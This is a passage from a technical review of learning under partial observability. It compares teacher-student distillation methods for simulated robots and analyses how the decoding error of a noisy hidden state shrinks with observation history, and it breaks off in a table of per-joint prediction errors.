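Knowing that a short window is enough does not tell a learner what to do with it. The learner must find out what tends to follow each window, and for that it has to reach every hidden state that matters, without ever seeing which state it is in. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, solve this problem with an algorithm called BaSeCAMP. It works in rounds:

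1. For each time step, the algorithm runs its current exploration policies until L steps earlier and then acts at random. It records which observation follows each combination of window and action.
2. It turns these counts into a model that treats each window as a state.
3. Using the model, it computes a small set of policies called a barycentric spanner. Adding and subtracting the observation frequencies of these policies, with weights between −2 and 2, reproduces the frequencies of any other policy in the model. It adds the set to its exploration policies.
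4. After the last round, it computes the best policy for each round's model, runs all of them in the real environment, and keeps the one that earns most.

The third step lets the learner explore states it cannot see. Under γ-observability, observation frequencies determine state frequencies, so the same weights reproduce how often any policy visits each hidden state. If some policy often reaches a state, at least one policy in the spanner must reach it too. The early models contain errors, so a spanner computed from one may miss states. Golowich and colleagues show that each round either already covers the states well enough or leads to a hidden state that earlier rounds had not visited enough, so slightly more than S × H rounds suffice.

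Song and colleagues combine this algorithm with their bound. For δ below 1/3 and any window length L, the learned policy satisfies, with high probability,

J(best observation-only policy) − J(learned policy) ≤ (8δ)^(L/3) · poly(S, X, H)

where X is the number of possible observations and poly stands for a polynomial. The guarantee concerns only avoidable losses, not the information cost. It holds under stochastic dynamics, where their guarantee for distillation does not apply. A developer who wants a better policy can lengthen the window and pay for more computation. The exponent is L/3 instead of L/2 because the exploration policies may visit some states only rarely, which gives the window a worse starting guess than the uniform one.

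The running time is (XA/δ)^O(L) times a polynomial in the remaining quantities. With 100 observations and four actions, there are 64 million windows of length 3 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ of length 6. The polynomial in the error bound is also large. For H = S = X = 100 and δ = 0.01, the proof's formulas give no guarantee until the window is at least 21 steps long, even with an unspecified constant set to 1. At that length there are more than 10⁵⁴ windows. The result shows that longer windows can remove the avoidable loss, but it can't be used to estimate how long a window a robot needs.

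The gain over the earlier learning result is greatest when the sensor is very good. Golowich and colleagues need a window that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, which makes both the computing time and the number of episodes quasipolynomial. If δ is about 1/S and the other quantities are polynomial in S, Song and colleagues need only a fixed window, and the computing time is polynomial. It is an open question whether a learner without access to states can succeed with polynomially many episodes in every γ-observable environment. Cai and colleagues need only polynomially many episodes when the learner can see states during training, but their computing time is still quasipolynomial.

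### Planning without forgetting

A window works because the distant past has little effect on the current belief. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, show that planning can take quasipolynomial time even when the distant past still matters to the belief. They call a sensor ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is.

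This definition of "decodable" is much weaker than that of Efroni and colleagues, which requires a window to determine the state with certainty. The hidden bit's sensor has ρ = 0.9, and a blank sensor with two possible states has ρ = 0.5 because a random guess is right half the time. The condition is also weaker than observability, since every γ-observable sensor is at least γ²/9-decodable. It is easier to check than observability because finding the best ρ for a given sensor takes polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

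The planner of Dobson and colleagues treats each observation as if it had probability ρ/2 of revealing the state, with no sign of whether it did. Over enough steps, at least one reveal is almost certain. For ρ = 0.9, a horizon of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1 each, and a permitted loss of 0.1 in total reward, their formula gives a window of 29 steps. Because the time of the latest reveal is unknown, the planner cannot simply ignore everything before it. It stores the recent window and a probability for each possible time of the latest reveal. These probabilities retain whatever information from the older history is still relevant.

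A plain frame stack has no such summary. Dobson and colleagues construct an environment with an informative sensor in which the belief stops depending on its starting point only after a number of steps proportional to S. A frame stack may need to cover that many steps, while their planner works with a much shorter window and its list of probabilities.

This result concerns planning in a known model rather than learning. The combination lock, for example, has two states at each step, so ρ is at least 0.5 even with blank observations. A planner that knows the model can get the combination from it, while a learner must try the sequences one by one. The result therefore shows that a good policy can have a compact description, but does not show how reinforcement learning would find it.

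### Exploration, images and practical algorithms

Belief contraction determines how much the student must remember, but not whether its training will reach the states where reward is available. Song and colleagues note that contraction alone does not formally guarantee that ordinary reinforcement learning on stacked frames succeeds, because errors can compound. BaSeCAMP addresses this by exploring systematically, but Song and colleagues' experiments use MrQ, a general-purpose deep reinforcement learning algorithm without a formal guarantee of success. Lee and colleagues' walking robot failed to learn when trained directly, which shows how much exploration can matter.

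Images are a separate difficulty because the running time contains X^O(L), where X is the number of possible observations. A 64 × 64 greyscale image can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ values, too many for any algorithm to store in a table. A neural network has to learn which differences between images matter, a problem that Song and colleagues deliberately leave out of their theory. This problem remains even with a perfect sensor (δ = 0), when one frame identifies the state and the belief contraction error is zero. Learning from rich observations without access to the state is still provably harder than the corresponding supervised learning problem, and state labels from a simulator avoid that harder problem.

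The students in Song and colleagues' experiments also lack the past actions that BaSeCAMP keeps in its windows. Two frames may therefore show that a leg has moved but not whether the student moved it or something pushed it.

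## The case for changing how the state is used in training

Reinforcement learning from observations does not use the simulator's state, while ordinary distillation uses it to train a teacher without considering what the student can see. Methods between these two train a teacher that the student can follow, let the student ignore the teacher in certain states, or use the state only to judge the student's actions. All are meant to reduce the imitation cost, the only part of the shortfall that training can change.

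### Refining the teacher on the student's results

*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a frozen lake. The reward is −2 for each action, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling through weak ice. The teacher knows where the weak ice is, so it crosses safely and averages a total reward of 10.66. The student sees a picture that doesn't show the weak ice. Its best policy is to walk round the lake, for a total of 4. If it copies the teacher, it crosses the lake, sometimes falls in, and averages −26.6.

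Their remedy, adaptive asymmetric DAgger or A2D, changes what the teacher is trying to achieve. With unlimited data, a student that copies a teacher π_θ takes each action with the teacher's probability, averaged over the belief:

π̂_θ(a | b) = Σₛ b(s) · π_θ(a | s)

A2D chooses the teacher's parameters θ to maximise the return of π̂_θ, the student that results from copying, rather than the teacher's own return, as ordinary training does. The student acts and is fitted to the teacher's actions in the states it visits, as in DAgger. The algorithm then adjusts the teacher using the rewards the student earned. On the lake, the student ends up on weak ice when it follows advice to cross, so the teacher gradually stops advising it to cross, even though the teacher could cross safely.

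The same process can train the teacher to gather information that only the student needs. In a second test, the student can take a detour to press a button that reveals the hazard. An ordinary teacher already sees the hazard and never presses the button, so its student scores −54, compared with 2 for the best observation-only policy. A2D reliably found the best policy in both tests, using about as much experience as reinforcement learning with a visible state. Reinforcement learning from the images found no good policy within the budget. Part of A2D's advantage is that the image network learns only by imitation, while the noisier reward-based updates apply to the teacher, whose input is a short list of facts. Both tests are small grids, although Warrington and colleagues also report success in a driving scenario.

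### Penalising what the student cannot predict

The teacher can also keep its own reward and pay a penalty for being hard to follow. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train it to maximise the expected sum of

r(s, a) − λ · D(teacher's action probabilities, student's action probabilities)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two distributions are identical, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the teacher learns to avoid states in which the student will be unable to follow it, even if they lie many steps ahead. A second term in the training pulls the teacher's actions directly towards the student's in the states it does visit. In a maze whose safe path looks just like lava to the student, the teacher learned to walk round the whole maze, and the student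 copied it successfully.

Computing the penalty requires the student's action at every step, which would normally mean rendering a camera image each time. Messikommer and colleagues avoid most of this rendering with a third network that predicts the student's action from the teacher's input, so only a sample of the steps needs images.

They also tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that must avoid pillars. The teacher knows the distance to each pillar, while the student has a camera with a limited field of view. A teacher trained with the penalty turns the camera towards where it is flying, which an ordinary teacher has no reason to do. The student succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 8% for DAgger. But a version without the penalty, in which teacher and student still shared their final network layer, reached 38%. With three training runs and a standard deviation of 11 points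 for that version, the quadrotor results are weak evidence of the penalty's own effect. The evidence is better for a robot arm that must open a drawer without blocking the camera's view of the handle. The paper's table gives 88% success with the penalty and the direct pull, and 61% without either, but its text gives a smaller gain of 17%.

### Pulling the teacher back after every step

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, keep the teacher close to the student throughout training. Each round of their method, GPO, has four steps:

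1. The teacher acts in the environment and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher slightly, using the state.
3. The student trains to match the improved teacher.
4. The teacher goes back to the student's policy, so that it again acts the same way in any two states that look alike to the student.

A two-door problem from the paper shows why the last step matters. A prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and it is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. The teacher always opens the correct door, but the student gets no clue where the prize is. A student that copies the teacher opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, whereas always opening the left door would earn 1.

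Suppose GPO starts with both policies at 50% for each door and multiplies the teacher's probability for each action by e^(0.1 × reward) before rescaling. When the prize is on the left, the teacher's probability of going left rises to 55.0%. When the prize is on the right, it falls to 47.5%. The student can only match the average, 51.2%, which is above 50% because the left prize is worth more. GPO then resets the teacher to 51.2% in both states, and the next round raises the student's probability of going left again. Without that reset, the teacher would eventually choose the correct door every time, and the student would end up back at 50%.

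Li and colleagues prove that when updates are exact and the teacher can represent any policy, each round changes the student just as a standard form of reinforcement learning would if applied to it directly. The student therefore gets the benefit of learning from reward while training only by imitation.

Practical versions of GPO are less exact. They let the teacher stay a little ahead of the student, pull it back only when the gap exceeds a threshold, and also train the student on reward. Li and colleagues tested them on simulated robots after removing joint velocities from the student's observations and adding noise. These versions generally did best, followed by reinforcement learning with a critic given the true state, and then by the version of GPO that trained the student by imitation alone. Imitation, the part of the method closest to the theorem, therefore did not account for all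 of its success.

The threshold also needs to be set carefully. In a hard memory game, a looser threshold made the student worse because the teacher relied on facts that the student's memory network had failed to keep, a problem that a longer history does not fix.

### Hiding the teacher's private information

A teacher can't rely on a fact that never reaches its policy. A developer could remove the facts that the student can't recover from its observations by hand, but would have to know which ones those are. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) learn which facts to remove instead. They extended the work later that year in *RAIL* (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning, 2026).

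RAIL uses two networks, called encoders, to turn the teacher's and the student's observations into codes of the same form. Training makes the two codes for the same moment similar and the codes for different moments distinguishable. A fact that only the teacher sees doesn't help with this matching, because nothing in the student's code can correspond to it. A policy then learns from reward using the teacher's code. At deployment, the developer replaces the teacher's encoder with the student's and keeps the policy.

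The policy's training must not change the encoders, because reward would then push the teacher's encoder to encode private facts again. Two further terms in the encoders' training bring paired codes closer together and limit how much each update to the encoders changes the policy's actions.

RAIL's tests cover four tasks. In Corners, the student doesn't know which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the cells around it, while the student sees only the three in front. CollectHealth asks the agent to find boxes in a room using a camera, and QuarterCheetah is a simulated running robot seen in partly masked images. The first three columns give the student's success rate and the last its return:

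| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Student-informed teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reinforcement learning from the student's observations | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| RAIL, with reward also training the encoders | 28% | 18% | 71% | 1,899 |

Mammadov and colleagues checked what the code contained by training another network to predict the target corner from it. The network was correct 25.4% of the time, about the 25% expected from guessing, but it predicted the agent's position perfectly. When the students were given the teacher's information, the other imitation methods matched or nearly matched their teachers, which supports the view that missing information had caused the failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning still performed as well as RAIL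 on the two grid tasks, so RAIL's advantage in final performance appears only in the two image tasks.

These tasks involve missing information but no sensor noise. The earlier paper assumes that each observation splits into a part that both agents share and a private part, and that the private parts are independent of each other once the shared part is known. The hidden bit from the first section doesn't fit this assumption, because the bit and the noisy reading have no part exactly in common but are far from independent. The encoder must either give the policy the bit, which the student can only estimate, or discard useful information. Mammadov and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce the learned policy, and such a guarantee would be particularly useful when sensors are noisy.

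### Choosing between imitation and reward, state by state

Sometimes the teacher is fixed, for example because it is a route planner that reads a map. Developers often have the student copy such a teacher first and then improve the student by reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which copying first does harm. An agent chooses among four doors. One needs a long code and hides a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two each hide a penalty of 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher goes straight to the door worth 2. Its student picks among the three unlocked doors at random and earns −2/3 on average. Reinforcement learning must then undo this habit and find the code by chance to reach the reward of 1.

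Their method, ADVISOR, decides in each state how much to trust the teacher. An auxiliary network sees only what the student sees and tries to imitate the teacher. The student then trains on

w(s) · (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) · (reinforcement learning loss)

where the weight w(s) is close to 1 if the auxiliary network's prediction matches the teacher's action and falls towards 0 as the mismatch grows.

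For example, a student might start in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and see only a few cells. The teacher walks straight to the goal, which is to the left half the time, so in the middle the auxiliary network can do no better than give each direction a 50% probability. The weight on imitation is therefore low there, and the student learns from reward to pick one direction and keep to it. Near either end, the student can see whether the goal is there, so the auxiliary network predicts the teacher correctly and the student learns by imitation. Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen tasks, from grids to realistic 3D buildings, and report that it outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two.

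A predictable action can still be a bad one for the student. Suppose the teacher at the frozen lake always steps onto the ice before steering around the weak patch. The auxiliary network predicts that first step perfectly, so ADVISOR trains the student to copy it, although the student should have stayed on the shore. Student-informed training handles this case better because its penalty includes the mismatches after a step as well as the one at the step itself.

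ADVISOR also gains little from a teacher that the student can seldom follow. Li and colleagues tested it with a separately trained teacher on a simulated four-legged robot whose state was partly hidden. It performed like plain reinforcement learning, so training the teacher brought no benefit.

### Giving the state only to the critic

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which predicts the return that will follow. When an action leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. Only the actor runs on the robot, so the critic can take the simulator's state as input. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, called asymmetric actor-critic, in which the actor learns without a teacher to copy.

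In their experiments, giving the critic the state worked much better than giving it images. DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower performance. Giving the critic the state is now common enough that the two camps are no longer clearly separate. *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the main example of reinforcement learning from images, so the paper's finding that distillation trains faster and more steadily comes from a comparison with a method that also uses the state.

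A critic that sees only the state can mislead the actor, because the return also depends on what the student has observed. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors and the other door gives nothing. Listening reveals which door is correct but reduces the return by 0.1. The student listens in one episode out of ten and then opens the correct door. In the other nine, it opens a door at random. The true expected return is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for listening and 0.5 for opening a door at random.

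Listening doesn't move the prize, so the state is the same before and after. A critic that reads only the state must give both moments one value, V. Of all the student's actions, 1/11 are listening, 1/2 open the correct door, and the rest open the wrong one. If the critic learns by adding each reward to its own estimate for the next state, V settles where

V = (1/11) · (V − 0.1) + (1/2) · 1

which gives V = 0.54. The critic then values listening at 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44, less than opening a door at random, and the actor learns to stop listening. In this example, the critic favours listening only if the student already listens in more than a quarter of its episodes.

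A critic that also receives the history can distinguish the two moments. It assigns a value of 1 once the student has listened, so listening gets its correct value of 0.9. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses such a critic to train policies that must look for information. The critic receives the state and a summary of the history, while the policy receives only the summary.

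Cai and colleagues also note the bias of state-only critics, and they weight the critic's values by the student's belief. Their algorithm uses the states seen in training to learn how to compute beliefs, then improves the policy on those beliefs. Early in training, its model of the sensor may be wrong, which could keep old mistakes in the belief indefinitely. Much of their work is on learning beliefs that depend little on the distant past even when the model is inaccurate. Their guarantee for γ-observable environments applies to this algorithm, and those environments include some where copying an optimal teacher provably fails.

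### Predicting the action without knowing the state

A cheaper change leaves distillation as it is and trains a teacher whose actions depend less on details the student can't see. Song and colleagues measure this dependence by the action-prediction error. At step h, for a student policy π, it is

ε_h^act(π) = E[1 − maxₐ Σₛ b_h(s) · π_teacher(a | s)]

The sum is the probability, given the student's history, that the teacher takes action a. The error is therefore the probability that the teacher takes an action other than its most likely one.

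The action-prediction error can be far smaller than the decoding error. Suppose that, given the student's observations, a pedestrian behind a lorry is on the left with probability 0.4, in the middle with probability 0.3, and on the right with probability 0.3. The best guess about the position is wrong 60% of the time, so the decoding error here is 0.6. If the teacher brakes in all three cases, the action-prediction error is zero. If it brakes in the first two and drives on in the third, the action-prediction error is 0.3.

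For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state, the action-prediction error never exceeds the decoding error, because the action it takes in the most likely state is at least as probable as that state. Song and colleagues prove that a student with the exact belief satisfies

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 · Σ_h ε_h^act(student)

This bound is a reason to look for a smooth teacher, one that acts similarly in similar states, because those are the states a student is most likely to confuse.

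### Teachers trained with motor noise

Song and colleagues add random motor noise to every action while the teacher trains, so the teacher must find a policy that still works when its movements are slightly off. They hope that such a policy will also depend less on exact knowledge of the state. Blurring the teacher's actions after training would make it smoother, but its earlier actions might then be wrong, because it chose them expecting to act precisely later.

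Song and colleagues trained teachers for a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They then used DAgger to distill each teacher into a student in an environment where the standard deviation was 0.2. They estimated each teacher's action-prediction error from the squared difference between predicted and actual actions. Some teachers trained with more noise had a lower error than the teacher trained at 0.2, even though that teacher's noise matched the environment. Their students also earned more reward than the matched teacher's student, by a large margin for the humanoid and a modest one for the dog.

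If training succeeds, the teacher trained at a noise level of 0.2 gets at least as much reward at that level as any other state-based policy. The better students therefore had a teacher that was no better at that level, so they must have lost less in the copying. When Song and colleagues removed the noise from the students' training environment, the benefit disappeared, and the best teacher to copy was one trained without noise. They suggest that the history then nearly determines the state, which leaves little ambiguity for a smoother teacher to reduce.

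The experiment doesn't show why smoothing helps. A student's mistakes disturb its movements much as motor noise does, so a teacher trained with extra noise may recommend better actions for a student that makes mistakes. DAgger doesn't rule out this explanation, because it leaves the teacher's recommendations unchanged.

Song and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a one-step toy model in which each state has a set of actions that earn the full reward. Suppose those actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 in one state and from 0.1 to 1.1 in another that looks the same. An optimal teacher may choose 0 in the first state and 1.1 in the second, and each choice fails in the other state. If noise can shift an action by up to 0.5, the only safe choice is 0.5 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and each also works in the other state. With more noise than that, no action is safe, and the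 best choices may again differ widely between states.

With a shift of at most 0.2, the teacher could still choose 0.2 in one state and 0.9 in the other. Both actions work in both states, but they are so far apart that the teacher's choice remains hard to predict. Song and colleagues warn that their assumptions do not guarantee that similar states have overlapping safe actions or that the teacher chooses among them consistently. The toy model therefore does not establish a general improvement, and they call the experiments largely a proof of concept. Smoothing does not help with the hidden bit, because the right answer there depends entirely on the state.

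### What the changes cost

The methods differ in which part learns from reward, and this largely determines how expensive and how stable the training is.

| Method | What learns from reward | What that part sees | Can the teacher stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | Teacher | State | No |
| Student-informed training | Teacher | State | No |
| GPO, practical versions | Teacher and student | State; observations | No |
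| RAIL | Shared policy | Teacher's code, with private facts removed | No |
| ADVISOR | Student | Observations | Yes |
| Asymmetric actor-critic | Student, judged by a critic | Observations; the critic sees the state | No teacher |
| Smoothing | Teacher | State | Only after its noisy training |

A weaker teacher is not a problem in itself, because only the student is deployed. On the frozen lake, a teacher that recommends walking around gives up the safe crossing, which the student could never have used. But restricting the teacher can go too far. In the QuarterCheetah task, the student-informed teacher earned 963 and its student 721, while RAIL's student earned 2,510 from the same observations. A student could therefore have achieved most of the performance that the student-informed teacher gave up. Mammadov and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing the penalty against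 the reward. Developers may have to find that balance again for each new task.

In ordinary distillation, the developer can finish the teacher, check it and then use it for as many students as needed. Training teacher and student together also removes this convenience, because each network learns from another that is still changing. When Mammadov and colleagues removed the term that limits sudden changes in RAIL's policy, the teacher's own success in TunnelVision fell from 100% to 55%.

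ADVISOR, GPO's practical versions and the asymmetric actor-critic all train the student on reward while it acts on its own observations, which brings back some of the difficulty that distillation was meant to avoid. A critic that sees the true state gives the actor better feedback on the actions it has tried, but the actor must still try the right ones. In the combination lock, for example, the critic could learn that a good state is worth more than a bad one only after some attempt had reached the reward.

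Smoothing avoids both problems because the developer still trains the teacher first and the student learns only by imitation. Choosing the noise level takes extra work, however. Song and colleagues found the best level by training five teachers for each robot and distilling each one.

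## Does the observation history reveal the state?

The three views differ first on how much the student can learn from its history. Cai and colleagues prove their guarantee for copying by assuming that the history determines the state exactly. Song and colleagues allow the sensor to err occasionally and ask whether the resulting uncertainty about the state shrinks over the episode. The answer depends on the belief update, in which a new observation concentrates the belief, on average, and a random transition usually spreads it out again.

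### A bit that never changes

The fixed hidden bit shows the first effect alone. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the student's best guess is whichever value has appeared more often, and it can break ties at random. After three readings, the guess is wrong only if at least two of them were wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The same calculation gives a decoding error of 0.1, 0.1, 0.028, 0.028 and 0.0086 over the first five steps, and about 0.0003 by the eleventh.

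The error falls only at odd steps. The second reading agrees with the first 82% of the time, and the student's guess then has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. The readings disagree the other 18% of the time, and the guess is then wrong half the time. The average error is 0.82 × 0.012 + 0.18 × 0.5, or 0.1, the same as after one reading. The second reading is still useful because the student can be confident when the two readings agree, and a third can break the tie when they don't.

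### A bit that sometimes flips

If the bit can flip between steps, older readings gradually become less relevant. A student that is certain of the bit now will be only 1 − p certain of it after the next transition, before it sees another reading. Applying the update rule by hand, with q = 0.1, gives these decoding errors:

| Flip probability p | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Lower limit from step 2 |
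|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (redrawn) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The lower limit in the last column is min(p, q), for p and q up to 1/2. To derive it, suppose somebody tells the student the true value of the bit one step ago. Extra information can't make the student's best guess worse, so the error with this help is a floor under the error without it. The help also makes all older readings redundant, because the earlier bits affect the current one only through the previous one. The student then has two clues, the previous value and the new reading:

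- **The reading matches the previous value.** The student names that value. It is wrong only if the bit flipped and the sensor also misread it, which has probability pq.
- **The reading differs from the previous value.** Either the bit flipped and the sensor was right, with probability p(1 − q), or the bit stayed the same and the sensor was wrong, with probability (1 − p)q. The student names the value that the likelier explanation implies, and is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities.

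The total is

pq + min{p(1 − q), (1 − p)q} = min(p, q)

The lowest achievable decoding error is zero if the bit never flips, however poor the sensor, and also if the sensor never errs, however often the bit flips. Doubt that no amount of history can remove requires both random change and sensor noise. This is why the lift that stops at a random floor was not a problem for Cai and colleagues, as long as each floor looked different from the door.

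The same argument works in any environment. From the second step on, decoding error is at least

E[1 − maxₛ P(s | previous state, last action, new observation)]

This quantity is zero under Cai and colleagues' deterministic filter condition. It is also zero for the fixed bit, which fails that condition only at the first step, so the bit's decoding error can fall towards zero.

When p is at least q, the floor is q, and a student achieves it by guessing that the bit matches the latest reading. Older readings can change how sure the student is, but they can't improve its guess. For q = 0.1, this starts at p = 0.09, slightly below q. At that flip rate, even a student that has seen an endless run of 1s is at most 90% sure that the next bit will be a 1, so a single reading of 0 cancels its confidence. Ordentlich and Weissman (2006), in *On the optimality of symbol-by-symbol filtering and denoising*,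 characterise a wider class of noisy processes in which the best estimate needs only the current observation.

### Rare flips

Memory is much more useful when flips are rare, but the error stays above the floor. Chigansky (2008), in *The entropy rate of the binary symmetric channel in the rare transitions regime*, quotes a theorem by Khasminskii and Zeitouni on the long-run error of the best possible guess. For the hidden bit, as p becomes small, it gives

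long-run decoding error ≈ p · ln(1/p) / [(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q)]

With q = 0.1, the denominator is about 1.76. The formula gives 0.0039 for p = 0.001 and 0.026 for p = 0.01, which is close to the 0.027 the student has already reached at step 5.

The logarithm comes from the delay in detecting a flip. Just before a flip, a well-informed student assigns the other value a probability of about p, the probability of a flip, so the odds against that value are roughly 1/p. Each reading after the flip shifts the logarithm of those odds towards the new value by 1.76 on average. The student therefore needs about ln(1/p)/1.76 readings to switch its estimate, which is 2.6 for p = 0.01. With one flip per 100 steps and 2.6 wrong guesses after each, the error is 0.026.

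Rarer flips reduce the total error but lengthen each delay, because the first contrary readings are more likely to be sensor mistakes and the student needs more of them to change its estimate. With p = 0.001, the delay is about 3.9 steps. For a robot, a few steps of delay after a slip could matter more than the average error suggests.

Using later observations as well removes most of this delay. *Entropy Rate for Hidden Markov Chains with rare transitions* (Peres and Quas, 2010) shows that the error rate is then proportional to p, without the logarithm. Later observations show roughly when the flip happened, and the uncertainty about its exact time doesn't grow as flips become rarer. But the student has to act before those observations arrive, so a test on complete recordings would make the problem look easier than it is. A test of whether the student could identify the state should therefore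 use only observations up to the moment of action.

### A theorem for deterministic dynamics

The fixed bit has only two states, and the student's actions do nothing to it. Song and colleagues prove that decoding error also falls exponentially in larger environments. Their result covers the noisy-sensor model with deterministic dynamics and a starting state that may be random. For any policy that acts on observations and past actions,

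ε_h(π) ≤ min{δ, (Cδ)^((h−1)/6)}

where C is a constant.

The first term, δ, doesn't depend on the dynamics. A student can always guess the state that its latest observation points to and be wrong with probability at most δ. So in this model, random transitions can't raise the decoding error above δ. They can only keep it from falling below δ, and the redrawn bit is the worst case.

The proof of the second term tracks V, the probability that the student's best guess of the state is wrong given its current history. The decoding error is the average of V.

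A deterministic transition can't increase V. It sends each state to exactly one successor, so all the probability on the most likely state moves to a single state. V may fall, because several states can lead to the same successor. For example, a robot that drives right for four steps in a corridor of five cells, stopping at the wall, ends up in the last cell wherever it started, so its position can be determined without a sensor.

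An observation can't increase V on average, because the student could always ignore it, but a single misleading observation can increase V a lot. For example, after two readings of 1, the student is 98.8% sure that the fixed bit is 1. If the third reading is 0, its confidence falls back to 90%.

Together these two facts make V a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. A supermartingale can stay constant for ever, so the proof must also show that V falls. Song and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ^(1/3), one observation cuts V to at most δ^(1/3) of its previous value. For δ = one in a million, each observation has at least a 97% chance of cutting V by a factor of 100 or more. Usually the observation points to the state to which the student already assigned the highest probability. The other states can then have produced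 it only through the arbitrary emissions, which have weight δ, so those states lose most of their probability.

That leaves the rare observations that increase V. Let ε = 3δ^(1/3). In the worst case the two facts allow, V shrinks by a factor of ε most of the time, and with probability ε it grows by nearly 1/ε, so its average stays the same. As in the proof of the belief contraction bound, the average of the square root does fall, here to at most 2√ε of its previous value. Since V never exceeds 1, it is never larger than its square root, so after h − 1 steps its average is at most

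(2√ε)^(h−1) = (1,728 · δ)^((h−1)/6)

The constant C is therefore 1,728, which makes the bound very loose. The second term shrinks over time only if δ is below 1/1,728, or about 0.0006. Even for δ = 0.0001, it doesn't drop below the first term until step 33. For the fixed bit with δ = 0.1, the theorem gives 0.1 at every step, although the true error falls to 0.0086 by the fifth. The theorem supports the claim that uncertainty about the state decreases over time when the dynamics are deterministic, but nobody could use it to work out how many observations a particular robot needs.

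The theorem also relies on sensor noise that is independent from step to step. Suppose a fault is present in 10% of episodes and inverts every reading in those episodes. The readings within an episode then always agree, and the student's error stays at 0.1 forever, even though the bit never changes and nothing random happens after the start. Counting the fault as part of the state doesn't help, because no single reading could then identify the whole state, as with the arm that blocks the camera.

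### Why more memory may not help

The belief contraction theorem holds under any dynamics because a random transition blurs the belief from the full history and the belief from the window in the same way. Decoding error instead measures how far the belief is from certainty. When the environment moves at random, the teacher sees which outcome occurred, but the student can only infer it from the next observation.

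With the redrawn bit, a window of one observation already gives the exact belief, so the belief contraction error is zero, but the decoding error is still 0.1. Lengthening the window to a thousand observations would change neither the student's belief nor how often it makes mistakes.

Three readings of the fixed bit cut the error to 0.028 because they all measure the same bit. Readings of a redrawn bit at three successive steps measure three different bits, so a longer memory does not reduce the error. Three sensors reading the redrawn bit at the same step would also cut the error to 0.028, provided their mistakes were independent. Reducing this kind of doubt therefore requires better sensing.

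Between these extremes, memory reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In the table, a student that used only the latest reading would have an error of 0.1 in every row. Using the full history lowers the error by step 5 to 0.027 when p = 0.01, but only to 0.069 when p = 0.05. In the latter case, the error can never go below 0.05.

In slides for the seminar talk, Song and colleagues use this to distinguish the two training methods. Their guarantee for reinforcement learning from observations requires only a small belief contraction error, while their guarantee for distillation also requires a small decoding error. They label the decoding error "controllable" under deterministic dynamics and "irreducible" under stochastic dynamics. The second label is slightly too broad, because stochastic dynamics leave no irreducible error if the observations reveal each random outcome. Distillation can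 also succeed despite a high decoding error if the action-prediction error is low.

Most robots would face both kinds of uncertainty. The weight of a load stays the same throughout an episode, so a student can estimate it with increasing accuracy from how the robot moves. Each gust of wind is new, so what the robot sensed a minute ago is little help in estimating it. A long memory could therefore help the student estimate the load's weight but not the wind.

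### A test on simulated robots

Outside toy examples, nobody can compute the exact belief from camera images, so Song and colleagues measured the errors of neural networks trained to predict the state. For each of three simulated tasks (a running two-legged walker, a walking humanoid and a walking dog), they recorded 2,000 episodes of a teacher. They trained separate networks to predict the full state from the last one, two, three, four or five images, and tested them on 100 further episodes of the same teacher.

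The errors were largest in the first steps of an episode and became smaller later, but didn't disappear. Harder tasks tended to have larger errors, with the humanoid and the dog harder to predict than the walker. Training a separate network for each time step, or giving the early steps more weight, made no significant difference.

Some parts of the state were much harder to predict than others. Song and colleagues rescaled the state variables by their mean and standard deviation, so a network that always predicted the average would have a squared error of about 1. The five worst and five best predictions were:

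| Hardest to predict | Squared error | Easiest to predict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ankle, angular velocity | 0.82 | Left elbow, joint angle | 0.006 |
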